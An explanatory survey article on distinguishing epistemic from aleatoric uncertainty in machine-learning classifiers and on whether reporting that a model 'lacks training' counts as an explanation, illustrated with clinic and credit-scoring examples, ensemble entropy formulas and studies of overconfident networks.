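# Model uncertainty as an explanation: telling users that a model lacks training data or training

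## Background: what a model can fail to know

A machine-learning model returns an answer for almost any input, including inputs nothing like the data it learned from. Explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make such answers understandable to people, usually explains an answer by identifying the input features that mattered most or a change to the input that would have flipped the result. Since about 2020, some researchers have argued that when a model has little basis for its answer, the explanation given to the user should be that the model had too little relevant data or training.

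### A classifier and its training data

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from training data, a collection of examples that each pair a list of features with a label, the recorded correct class. A learning algorithm searches a family of candidate rules for one that makes few mistakes on these examples, and developers then apply that rule to inputs whose labels are unknown. Most classifiers output a probability for each class and predict the class with the highest probability.

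All of this relies on new inputs resembling the old ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) warn in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that models usually work much worse once the conditions of use change. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use a distribution shift. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Explainability through uncertainty*, give the example of a model that forecasts demand for a product. When a competitor changes its prices, the old patterns stop holding and the forecasts get worse, without any warning to the person relying on them.

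### Three patients

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) uses breast cancer diagnosis as its example throughout. A clinic might have three new patients to diagnose and records of 1,000 women aged 50 to 75. Each record has two features, the woman's age and the level of a marker in her blood on a scale from 0 to 100. On a graph with age along the bottom and marker level up the side, nearly all the women with a marker level below 30 are healthy, nearly all those above 70 have cancer, and the two groups mix about evenly around 50.

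Patient A is 60 and has a marker of 90. Many women in the records had almost the same values, and nearly all of them had cancer.

Patient B is also 60, with a marker of 50. The records hold plenty of women like her too, but half of them had cancer and half did not.

Patient C is 25, with a marker of 90. The nearest woman in the records is twice her age.

A prediction for patient A has solid support. The uncertainty about patient B is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or from overlap between the classes. Ten thousand more records of 60-year-olds with a marker of 50 would pin down the proportion more precisely, and the proportion would still be a half. The uncertainty about patient C is epistemic: it comes from a lack of knowledge about which rule is right. One rule that fits the records draws a flat boundary at a marker of 50 across all ages. Another runs flat down to age 50 and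 then bends upward, so that a marker of 90 is normal in a 25-year-old. The two agree on every woman in the records and disagree about C. Records of women in their twenties would settle the matter. (The gap is a realistic one. Bhatt and colleagues point out that breast cancer is commoner in older patients, so datasets can easily under-represent the young.)

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference between the two by comparing the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

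Distance from the data is only one cause of epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), also list small training sets, classes with few examples (such as one cat in a training set with 100 dogs), and a type of model that does not suit the phenomenon. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate doubt about whether the learned rule is close to the best one in its family from doubt about whether the family contains a good rule at all. They call the second kind "model uncertainty", which can confuse readers because Thuy and Benoit use the same phrase for epistemic uncertainty in general.

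Doubt about the family of rules is very hard to measure, and in practice most methods assume there is none. If the clinic considers only straight-line boundaries, the bent rule drops out and the remaining candidates more or less agree about patient C. Her measured epistemic uncertainty falls even though the clinic has examined no more 25-year-olds, so a low reading can come from an assumption as well as from evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same effect with a query point on which all the straight boundaries that fit the data agree, while the curved ones disagree.

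### Why one probability hides the difference

Suppose the clinic's model computes the probability of cancer from the marker *m* as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1(m − 50))).

The model ignores age, which made no difference among the women in the records. Patients A and C both get a probability of 0.98. If C's marker had been 50, she would have got 0.5, like patient B. The output depends on which side of the boundary a patient falls and how far from it, so it doesn't show how many training examples are nearby.

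Real networks show the same weakness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier got wrong. It labeled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83 percent and the other "stone wall" with a probability of 88 percent.

Averaging the predictions of many candidate rules does not by itself show whether a model lacks knowledge, because the average discards their spread. A coin known to be fair has a 1/2 probability of landing heads. If nobody knows anything about the coin and every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, the average is also 1/2. Thuy and Benoit give small examples of four network predictions for the same input. Four predictions of 0.5 average to 0.5, and so do two predictions of 1 and two of 0. In the first case, the predictions all indicate that the classes overlap, as they do for patient B. In the second, the predictions conflict,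 as those of the flat and bent rules do for patient C. Distinguishing these cases requires more than the averaged probability, such as the individual predictions of several models. Entropy formulas can then measure how much those predictions disagree. An ordinary network trained once gives only one prediction per input, so there is no disagreement to measure.

Many Bayesian statisticians say the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter when a choice is forced, because the choice then depends only on the final probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree, but reply that choices are often not forced. The clinic can postpone a diagnosis, order another test or hand the case to a specialist, and which of these makes sense depends on whether the patient looks like B or like C.

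### Reducible by what?

The usual distinction between reducible (epistemic) and irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty depends on agreeing what may change. If the clinic adds a second blood test that separates the women with a marker of 50 into ill and healthy, patient B's supposedly irreducible uncertainty disappears. But a model with more features needs more data to fit, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, so the extra test also adds some epistemic uncertainty.

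Researchers have recently debated the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the split contradictory and proposes to replace it. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, shows that even the definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. If the data have ruled out all but two rules, one giving cancer a probability of 1 and the other 0, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement between the rules, but close to zero when defined by how many rules are left. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps both terms, provided that whoever uses them states which resource they mean, whether more data, more features or a richer family of rules.

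The most consequential of these results for a message about missing training comes from Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Young builds a toy problem with two regions of inputs. A single hidden coin toss fixes every label in region 1, while each label in region 0 is a separate, independent toss. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1. No amount of this data reduces the uncertainty, which is still one bit after a million examples, but one labelled example from region 1 removes it. None of the uncertainty is aleatoric, since anyone who knew the hidden toss would know the label. Young concludes that more of the same data can remove only part of epistemic uncertainty, and that removing the rest takes data from somewhere else.

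The toy problem is extreme because real regions are usually related, but the effect persists when the missing region has a little coverage. If a share η of the data comes from that region, the number of examples needed grows like 1/η. If one new record in ten thousand belonged to a woman in her twenties, 300 more records would have about a 3 percent chance of including at least one. For patient C, telling the clinic that its model "needs more data" would be true but nearly useless without specifying which data.

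### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

Such a message would replace or accompany two common kinds of explanation. A feature attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to one prediction. SHAP computes these scores using game theory, treating the features as players who share the credit for a result. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the input and takes the scores from that model. For patient A, an attribution would give nearly all the credit to the marker and almost none to age. A counterfactual explanation presents a similar input for which the outcome would differ. For example, it might tell a loan applicant that an income 10 percent higher would have meant approval. Some methods construct such an input, while others find the nearest training example with a different label. Both kinds of explanation are also available for patient C,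 but neither would show that the records contain nobody like her.

### How uncertainty came to count as an explanation

Risk analysts were already distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in the 1990s, before the terms were used in explanation. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, machine-learning papers were using the terms by 2012, and the terms became popular after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017. Much of that early use helped developers, for instance to choose which examples to label next.

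*Survey of XAI in digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and Lundström, 2020) lists four things that an explanation can help a person understand: a prediction, the inner workings of the network, its reducible uncertainty and its irreducible uncertainty. Digital pathology is the computer-aided study of tissue slides, and the survey raises the concern that a typical classifier always picks one of its predetermined outcomes, even when it has no evidence for any of them. Reducible uncertainty, as the survey defines it, means that the training was imperfect and did not cover the subject sufficiently. A better training scheme could lower it even without new data, so the term covers both missing data and inadequate training. The survey also objects to treating uncertainty and explanation as separate topics, and cites earlier authors who had done the same.

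In November of the same year, Bhatt and colleagues treated uncertainty and explanation as separate, complementary forms of transparency, and argued that developers should communicate uncertainty to users. In their view, an explanation gives reasons for a model's behaviour, while an uncertainty estimate helps people judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task.

*Explainable deep learning for efficient and robust pattern recognition* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) appeared in December 2021 as a guest editorial and survey for a special issue of the journal *Pattern Recognition*. Its highlights list visualization and uncertainty estimation together as explainable methods for deep networks. Thuy and Benoit credit it as the first work to make uncertainty estimation a third category of explanation method, alongside attribution methods such as SHAP and non-attribution methods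 such as counterfactuals. That credit needs a small qualification, because the pathology survey had treated reducible uncertainty as a separate topic sixteen months earlier, though as something to understand rather than as a class of method.

In 2024, Thuy and Benoit supplied the argument that Bai and colleagues had left out. They classified uncertainty estimates as local explanations, because every prediction gets its own, and as model-specific ones, because the techniques differ between types of model. They then claimed that uncertainty estimates have three of six properties that earlier researchers had wanted from explanations: they support trust, give people something to act on, and make a system more robust when the data shift. They left fairness, privacy and causality to other techniques. The argument shows that uncertainty estimates are useful in some of the ways explanations ought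 to be, but a sceptic could accept this and still deny that they explain why the model gave its answer.

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2025) proposes using an uncertainty estimate to answer that question. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the system would withhold the attribution or counterfactual and give the user this reason instead: "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". Under this scheme, a patient like A would get a feature attribution, a patient like B a counterfactual, and a patient like C the statement about training. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues describe Thuy and Benoit's paper as the closest to their own, but fault it for covering only neural networks and leaving out the other kinds of explanation.

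Later work uses the same quantities for related purposes. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats epistemic uncertainty as a low-compute indicator of whether an attribution would be reliable. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) belongs to a field that explains the uncertainty itself, by scoring how much each input feature contributes to it. Valdenegro-Toro's notes for third-year undergraduates suggest that a confidence score can serve as "a simple explanation" of a wrong prediction, namely that the model was uncertain and lacked the required knowledge. That explanation would be fair for patient C but false for patient B, and a confidence score alone is not enough for B's doctor to distinguish the two cases.

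## What a report of missing training explains, and how it differs from feature attribution

The clinic's model gives patients A and C the same probability of cancer, 0.98. A feature attribution also gives them the same explanation because of how attribution methods calculate their scores, although only patient A resembles anyone in the records.

### How an attribution divides a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. For an input with M features and any group S of them, let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in S keep the values they have in this input and the others vary as they do in the data. Feature j then gets the score

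φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when feature j joins the group. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. Together the scores add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.

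The clinic's model has two features, so they can be fixed in only two orders. Suppose the model's average prediction over the records is 0.5. Fixing patient A's marker at 90 raises the average prediction to 0.98, whether or not her age is already fixed, because the model ignores age. The marker's score is ½ × 0.48 + ½ × 0.48 = 0.48, and age's score is 0. Patient C's scores are also 0.48 and 0.

Under the strict formula, when the group contains only age, v(S) is the average prediction for women aged 25, but the records include no women of that age. The usual workaround is to assume that the features are independent. The program then takes all 1,000 records, changes every age to 25 and averages the model's outputs. The calculation can always be completed because the model returns a number for each of these invented women.

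Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores meets three conditions: the scores account for the whole prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. None of these conditions concerns how many training examples lie near the input.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model is linear and adds 0.01 points for every thousand of annual income, and the mean income in the training data is 50 thousand. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to a feature's weight times the distance of its value from the mean. Income therefore contributes 0.01 × (60 − 50) = 0.1 points for an applicant earning 60 thousand, and 0.01 × (400 − 50) = 3.5 points for one earning 400 thousand.

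If no income in the training data exceeded 80 thousand, the largest contribution among the training examples was 0.3, and the bank has no evidence that the line keeps rising up to 400 thousand. The figure of 3.5 still describes the model correctly, because the output is 3.5 points higher than it would be for the same applicant on an average income. But the calculation uses only the mean of the income data.

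Zhu and colleagues found a real case in Glass, a small public dataset for identifying types of glass. They picked the test sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and SHAP ranked barium content and refractive index as its most important features. When they plotted those two features, the sample lay apart from the training data. The linear formula suggests why this might happen. Scores grow with distance from the mean, so an outlier can get its highest scores on the very features that make it an outlier. A user would probably read those scores as strong evidence for the predicted class. (This was the most extreme sample in the test set, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.)

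### What the report is about

A second bank could have the same formula and the same mean income, but training data that include many applicants earning up to 500 thousand. For an applicant earning 400 thousand, the attribution would be 3.5 at both banks, but a report of missing training would be correct only at the first. The difference is in the records each bank used to fit the formula, and the formula doesn't show it. Valdenegro-Toro makes the related point that inputs have no epistemic uncertainty by themselves, and that it appears only once a model makes a prediction from them.

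The two explanations are also useful to different people. A rejected applicant who earns 60 thousand can work out from a feature attribution that another 10 thousand would add 0.1 points, and may decide to pay off a debt instead. Applicants can do nothing about gaps in the bank's records, but the bank can look for past loans to high earners, retrain the model or pass the application to a loan officer. In the clinic, patient C's doctor could send her to a specialist the same day, while collecting records of younger women might take years.

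None of this helps if the bank's measure of uncertainty misses the gap, as the clinic's would if it covered only straight-line boundaries. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes the same weakness in linear models. Suppose the first bank fits two linear models, with income weights of 0.008 and 0.012. For the applicant earning 400 thousand, income contributes 2.8 points in the first model and 4.2 in the second. If the other features add nothing and the bank converts a score s into a probability of repayment with 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), the models give 0.94 and 0.99. These probabilities are so close that a report triggered by disagreement between the models would probably not appear.

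### Error bars on attribution scores

Some similar-sounding research concerns the uncertainty of the attribution scores. LIME fits its linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input, called perturbations, and the sampling version of SHAP does much the same, so the scores vary somewhat from one random draw to the next. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, fit the linear model with Bayesian regression, which gives each score a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent.

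They illustrate this with one person from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending. With 100 perturbations the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 the intervals were much narrower, and being female clearly mattered most. Slack and colleagues also give a formula for how many more perturbations a user needs to reach a chosen interval width. Halving the width takes about four times as many perturbations in total.

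All those extra perturbations go through the same trained model. Slack and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the scores falls to zero as the number of perturbations grows. The first bank could therefore put a very narrow interval around its high earner's 3.5 without finding any more high earners.

Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, come closer to the question of missing data. They want to know what explanation the best possible model would have, but nobody has that model. One of their methods collects all the models whose training error is close to the lowest achievable and finds the smallest and largest score that any of them gives a feature. If every income weight from 0.008 to 0.012 fits the bank's data about equally well, the contribution of income lies between 0.08 and 0.12 for the applicant earning 60 thousand, and between 2.8 and 4.2 for the one earning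 400 thousand.

These intervals do depend on the training data. Marx and colleagues trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 handwritten digits and explained each network's prediction for the same image of a 2. The intervals on the pixels' scores narrowed as the training set grew. They also note that a flexible model could drastically change its prediction for a rare input without changing any other prediction on the dataset, which is close to patient C's situation.

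Even so, a prediction can be supported by the training data when its attribution is uncertain. Suppose two features always have the same value, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second. The models make identical predictions on these inputs, but their attributions are opposite, so an interval covering both would run from no credit to full credit for each feature. In a simulation by Marx and colleagues, two features were highly correlated but only one affected the outcome. Linear models fitted to 100 subsamples of the data consistently underestimated that feature's importance, so even the spread across retrained models can miss the right attribution.

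Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, apply a similar idea to images. They randomly vary a network's weights and produce a heatmap of important pixels for each version. For a photograph that the network classified as a castle, the ordinary heatmap highlighted both the castle and a gas lamppost. A more cautious heatmap, which used the 5th percentile of each pixel's scores, still highlighted the castle but not the lamppost. This shows which parts of the explanation stay stable when the weights vary, but not whether the network had seen enough castles.

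Sokol and colleagues object that common definitions of explanation uncertainty mix variation from the model with variation from the explanation method. If someone ran LIME once on each of ten retrained networks, the scores would differ because of both the retraining and LIME's different perturbations, so their spread alone would be a poor guide to missing training.

### Attributions of the uncertainty

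Feature attribution can also divide a model's uncertainty among the features. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but replace the average prediction, v(S), with the entropy of the outcome once the features in S are known, which measures how unpredictable the outcome still is. In their example, one feature sets the average of the outcome and another sets how widely it scatters around that average. Ordinary Shapley values credit only the first feature, while the entropy version also credits the second. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) takes a closely related approach. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) calls the features' contributions to the uncertainty an "uncertainty explanation" and derives them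 from the error in reconstructing each feature.

The scatter in that example is aleatoric, so an attribution of uncertainty may have nothing to do with missing training. When the uncertainty is epistemic, the attribution is more closely related to a report of missing training. For patient C, a good method should single out age. Her doctor would still need to know that the records contain no young women, because a high score for age does not show which ages are missing.

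The same calculation can sometimes produce both error bars on scores and attributions of uncertainty. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* uses a method that explains each member of an ensemble separately and treats the variance of a feature's score across members as that feature's uncertainty. The method requires attributions that are linear in the prediction and add up to it, which rules out LIME and the versions of SHAP that use random sampling.

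When scores add up to the prediction, the variance of the prediction equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of the scores. This method keeps only the variances. Suppose the two models with identical features both predict 1, but one gives the features scores of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0 and 1. Each feature's score has a variance of 0.25, but the negative covariance between the scores cancels these variances, so the prediction has no variance. The method would still assign an uncertainty of 0.25 to each feature. Someone who took that as a sign of missing training would be mistaken, because the models agree on the prediction.

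### Thuy and Benoit's case for calling uncertainty an explanation

These points don't settle whether a report of missing training should count as an explanation. Thuy and Benoit base their case on trust, action and robustness. People have more reason to rely on a model's other predictions if it can output "I do not know". Users can send uncertain cases to a human expert. If uncertainty rises when the data shift, withholding the most uncertain predictions keeps the rest accurate.

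Thuy and Benoit tried this on online courses, predicting which students would earn a certificate. The training data came from 2,000 students in an introductory MIT programming course in autumn 2012. They compared an ordinary network with two methods that produce several predictions per student. A deep ensemble trains several networks, here ten, from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

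| Students tested | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same term | 88.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| Same course, next term | 63.9 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| Harvard course on the ancient Greek hero, next term | 27.9 | 45.1 | 31.0 |

The ordinary network, the ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout all did badly on the Greek course. The smaller class made up 28 percent of its students, and the ordinary network apparently predicted that class for nearly everyone. It also became more confident as the courses became less familiar, while the other two became less certain. When Thuy and Benoit withheld the most uncertain 95 percent of predictions for the Greek course, the ensemble was right on 95 percent of the rest and Monte Carlo dropout on 80 percent. The ordinary network's accuracy did not improve.

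This is decent evidence for robustness, but achieving it would require an adviser to judge 19 out of every 20 students, so the sensible action would be to stop using the model on that course. The experiment ranked predictions by total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, so it did not test whether identifying a lack of training helps. No users took part, so the claim about trust has been argued for but not tested.

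Their label "model-specific" is also loose. Watson and colleagues note that the same entropy formulas work for both the trees of a random forest and the different networks that Monte Carlo dropout produces.

### Testing "because the model lacks training"

Zhu and colleagues make a bolder claim, since their message presents the lack of training as the reason for the prediction itself. But the message does not explain why the model predicted cancer rather than no cancer for patient C, because the records would contain just as few young women if the model had predicted no cancer.

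In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller writes that people who ask why something happened usually mean "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is the alternative they had in mind (the foil). A good answer cites something that distinguishes the two. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot was a reason to do either.

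The word "because" raises another difficulty. On one common view of causation, which Miller also sets out, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose the clinic collects records of women in their twenties and finds that the flat rule was right. The retrained model still predicts cancer for patient C, so the lack of data did not cause the prediction. If the records instead show that the bent rule is right, the prediction changes, so the lack of data was a cause. Until the clinic has those records, it cannot know whether the lack of data caused the prediction.

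The best reply is that the report answers a different question, namely why patient C's prediction lacks support when patient A's has it. Miller's survey includes questions of this form, which ask why one object has a property while another has a different one. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that such comparisons work best when the two cases have largely similar histories, because the differences then stand out. Patients A and C fit this well because they have the same marker level and the same probability from the same model, but the records contain many women like A and none like C. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds, also from Lipton, that a contrastive answer can be complete without listing every cause. The clinic can therefore explain why C's prediction is poorly supported without explaining everything that went into it.

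Miller gives an example in which the training data serve as an answer. An imagined program labels a picture as a spider because the animal has eight legs. When a user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, the program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labeled as spiders. A doctor could likewise ask what basis the clinic's model has for predicting that a marker of 90 means cancer at the age of 25. The honest answer is that nothing in its training data shows this. When the imagined user asks why the animal isn't an octopus, the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Some inputs fall outside a model's purpose, and it would be misleading to tell the user that the model "lacks training" on them.

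A sceptic could still say that this concerns justification rather than explanation. Miller defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. A report of missing training does look like an admission that the clinic has no such account for patient C, so the sceptic's description seems fair, but the report is just as useful.

A bigger worry is that the report can be circular. If "poorly supported" means only that epistemic uncertainty is high, and such uncertainty is by definition due to a lack of knowledge, then blaming a lack of training explains almost nothing. The report avoids this when it includes a checkable fact, such as the age of the youngest woman in the records. A better message for the doctor might be: "The model predicts cancer because the marker is high. Its records include no women under 50, so they do not show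 whether the same cut-off applies at 25."

Zhu and colleagues would drop the first sentence of that message. They argue that an attribution explains the model, and that the model represents only the population its data came from. This is a good reason for caution if the doctor wants to learn about her patient. But Marx and colleagues distinguish explaining a model to learn about the world from explaining it to check the model. A developer checking the clinic's model would especially want to see the attribution for patient C, because the score of zero for age shows that the model treats a 25-year-old like a 60-year-old. The case for hiding the attribution from everyone needs the further premise that attributions become unstable where epistemic uncertainty is high, which is the idea behind *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

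## Measuring missing knowledge by disagreement between models

Hiding an attribution and reporting missing training both require a numerical estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The usual method is to make several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ.

### Why models disagree where data are sparse

Training corrects a model only where there are examples it could get wrong. Any rule that labelled a 60-year-old with a marker of 90 as healthy would misclassify many women in the clinic's records, so every well-trained model makes much the same prediction for patient A. For patient C, nothing in the records favours the flat rule over the bent one, and the rule a learning algorithm arrives at can depend on just the random numbers it started from. Thuy and Benoit call this underspecification, meaning that a large network can represent many functions that fit the training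 data well but generalise differently.

So if the clinic trains several models and they disagree about patient C, the records probably don't contain enough information to determine the right prediction for her. This test works only if the collection includes some models that follow the flat rule and some that follow the bent one.

### Forests, ensembles and dropout

A random forest consists of decision trees, which differ mainly because each is built from a different random sample of the data. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the marker is above 52. To build one tree, the program draws 1,000 records at random from the clinic's 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, so some records are drawn several times and a little over a third are never drawn. Usually the program also restricts each question to a random selection of the features. To diagnose a new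 patient, it follows her answers down each tree to a small group of training records and uses the share of those records that are cancer cases as the tree's probability. A forest of 100 trees produces 100 probabilities, and the forest's prediction is their average.

The networks in a deep ensemble all learn from the same 1,000 records. They differ because each starts from different random weights and processes the records in a different random order, and training can end at many different solutions. The ensemble averages the networks' predictions with equal weight. Training each network takes a lot of computation, so ensembles usually have only five to ten members, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022). That can be too few to reveal disagreement. If one in ten of the rules that fit the clinic's records bends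 upward and the rest are flat, five randomly chosen rules would all be flat 59 percent of the time, and ten would all be flat 35 percent.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at every step so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so each run gives a slightly different prediction for the same patient. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) averaged 30 runs with half the hidden units switched off each time, and found that 10 runs gave the same results.

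In theory, the average should cover every possible setting θ of the network's weights, each weighted by its probability given the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so researchers use a handful of predictions instead. Thuy and Benoit treat Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation of the integral. They treat deep ensembles as a fundamentally different approach, because an ensemble gives equal weight to a few good networks.

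### Splitting the uncertainty in two

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If M models give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, with an average of p̄, then

total uncertainty = H(p̄),

aleatoric uncertainty = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M,

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the reasoning behind the middle line. Fixing a single model removes any doubt about which model is right, so any entropy left in the outcome must be aleatoric. Since nobody knows which model is right, the formula averages this entropy over all of them. The difference in the last line is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which is how much we would learn about the outcome, on average, by finding out which model is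 right.

The table gives the results, in bits, for four models and one patient.

| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The four predictions of 0.5 fit patient B. The split predictions fit patient C if two of the models follow the flat rule and two follow the bent one. The total uncertainty is 1 bit for both patients. For patient C, however, each model is fairly sure on its own, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models.

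Variance can replace entropy throughout. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) gives this version for models that predict a number, and it also works here if cancer counts as 1 and health as 0. The variance of one prediction is p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of the models' predictions around their average. For the split predictions, the total is 0.25, the aleatoric part 0.09 and the epistemic part 0.16. In the other two cases the epistemic part is still 0.

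### False reassurance

The clinic would expect roughly four predictions of 0.95 for patient A, and it would get roughly the same for patient C if all four models happened to follow the flat rule. Epistemic uncertainty is 0 in both cases because the formula uses only the predictions, not the training data. Under Zhu and colleagues' scheme, C's doctor would then get a feature attribution and no warning. That may be worse than having no measure, because a doctor who has seen warnings about other patients will take the lack of one as a good sign.

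A standard random forest makes this mistake about patient C every time. The program places each question about age between two ages in the records, so every cut-off is above 50. A woman of 25 therefore gives the same answers as a woman of 50 with the same marker and ends up in the same group in every tree. She gets the same 100 probabilities, and adding more trees would not separate the two women.

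Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, can be overconfident for a different reason. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a network's confidence, meaning the probability of its top class, approaches 100 percent far from the data in almost every direction. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. An input that keeps being scaled up eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the top class's score and the other scores keeps growing, and so does the top class's probability. The proof requires that no two classes have the same slopes within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

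The clinic's one-line formula behaves the same way. If a nurse types a marker of 900 instead of 90, the model's probability of cancer is practically 1. Halving or doubling the formula's slope would barely change this, so an ensemble of such models would agree almost perfectly about a patient with an impossible marker value. But the theorem is about one network at a time, so two ReLU networks could also become certain of opposite classes, and their disagreement would then be as high as possible.

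Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Scaling takes pixels beyond their maximum brightness, but when the researchers forced the images back into the valid range, at least 98.7 percent still produced more than 95 percent confidence. The CIFAR-10 network also had an average confidence of 80 percent on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, compared with 95 percent on its own test images.

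Their remedy also trains the network to give every class the same probability on noise images, altered slightly to make the network as confident as possible. Average confidence on the house numbers fell to 26 percent without any loss of accuracy on the ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, which holds similar photographs of other kinds of object, it stayed at 76 percent. The remedy may therefore fail for patient C, who looks much more like the women in the records than noise looks like a photograph. Scaled-up noise could also still produce 99.9 percent confidence, and Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture would solve the problem. They proved that another type of network, whose units are active only near particular training examples, gives all classes almost equal probability far from the data. Measures based on distance from the training data use the same idea.

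Young shows that models can also agree because their training went well. In the two-region problem, the training data contain no information about region 1, so the best available prediction there is 0.5. Some recent predictors learn from many related problems, and Young proves that, under ideal training, all such predictors converge on the best prediction. Four of them would each predict 0.5. The formula would then give one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, when there is actually one bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty.

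For ensembles that fit one fixed dataset exactly, Young derives α²‖P_N x‖² as the variance between members, where P_N x is the part of the input in directions the training data do not cover and α is the scale of the random starting weights. Because of the P_N x term, disagreement grows as inputs become less familiar, so the measure can still rank patient C above patient A. But whoever sets up the training chooses α, and doubling it quadruples the variance with no change in the data. A threshold for reporting missing training therefore means little until someone has calibrated it for that ensemble.

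### Large models and small training sets

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. It should also rise with model size, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath found that estimates from common methods often do neither.

They trained ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, on parts of CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty fell as the number of training images grew beyond about 1,000, but below that it rose as the number grew. In that lower range, it was about the same for images the ensemble got wrong as for those it got right, so it gave hardly any information about which predictions were wrong.

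Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the size of simpler networks. Large networks with few training images should have had the highest uncertainty, but their uncertainty dipped, which the researchers call the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Inside it, average epistemic uncertainty was lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10's own test images, so using it to detect unfamiliar images would have worked worse than random guessing. The same thing happened with small networks trained on many images. A clinic that trained a large network on a few hundred records would badly need reports of missing training but might get very few.

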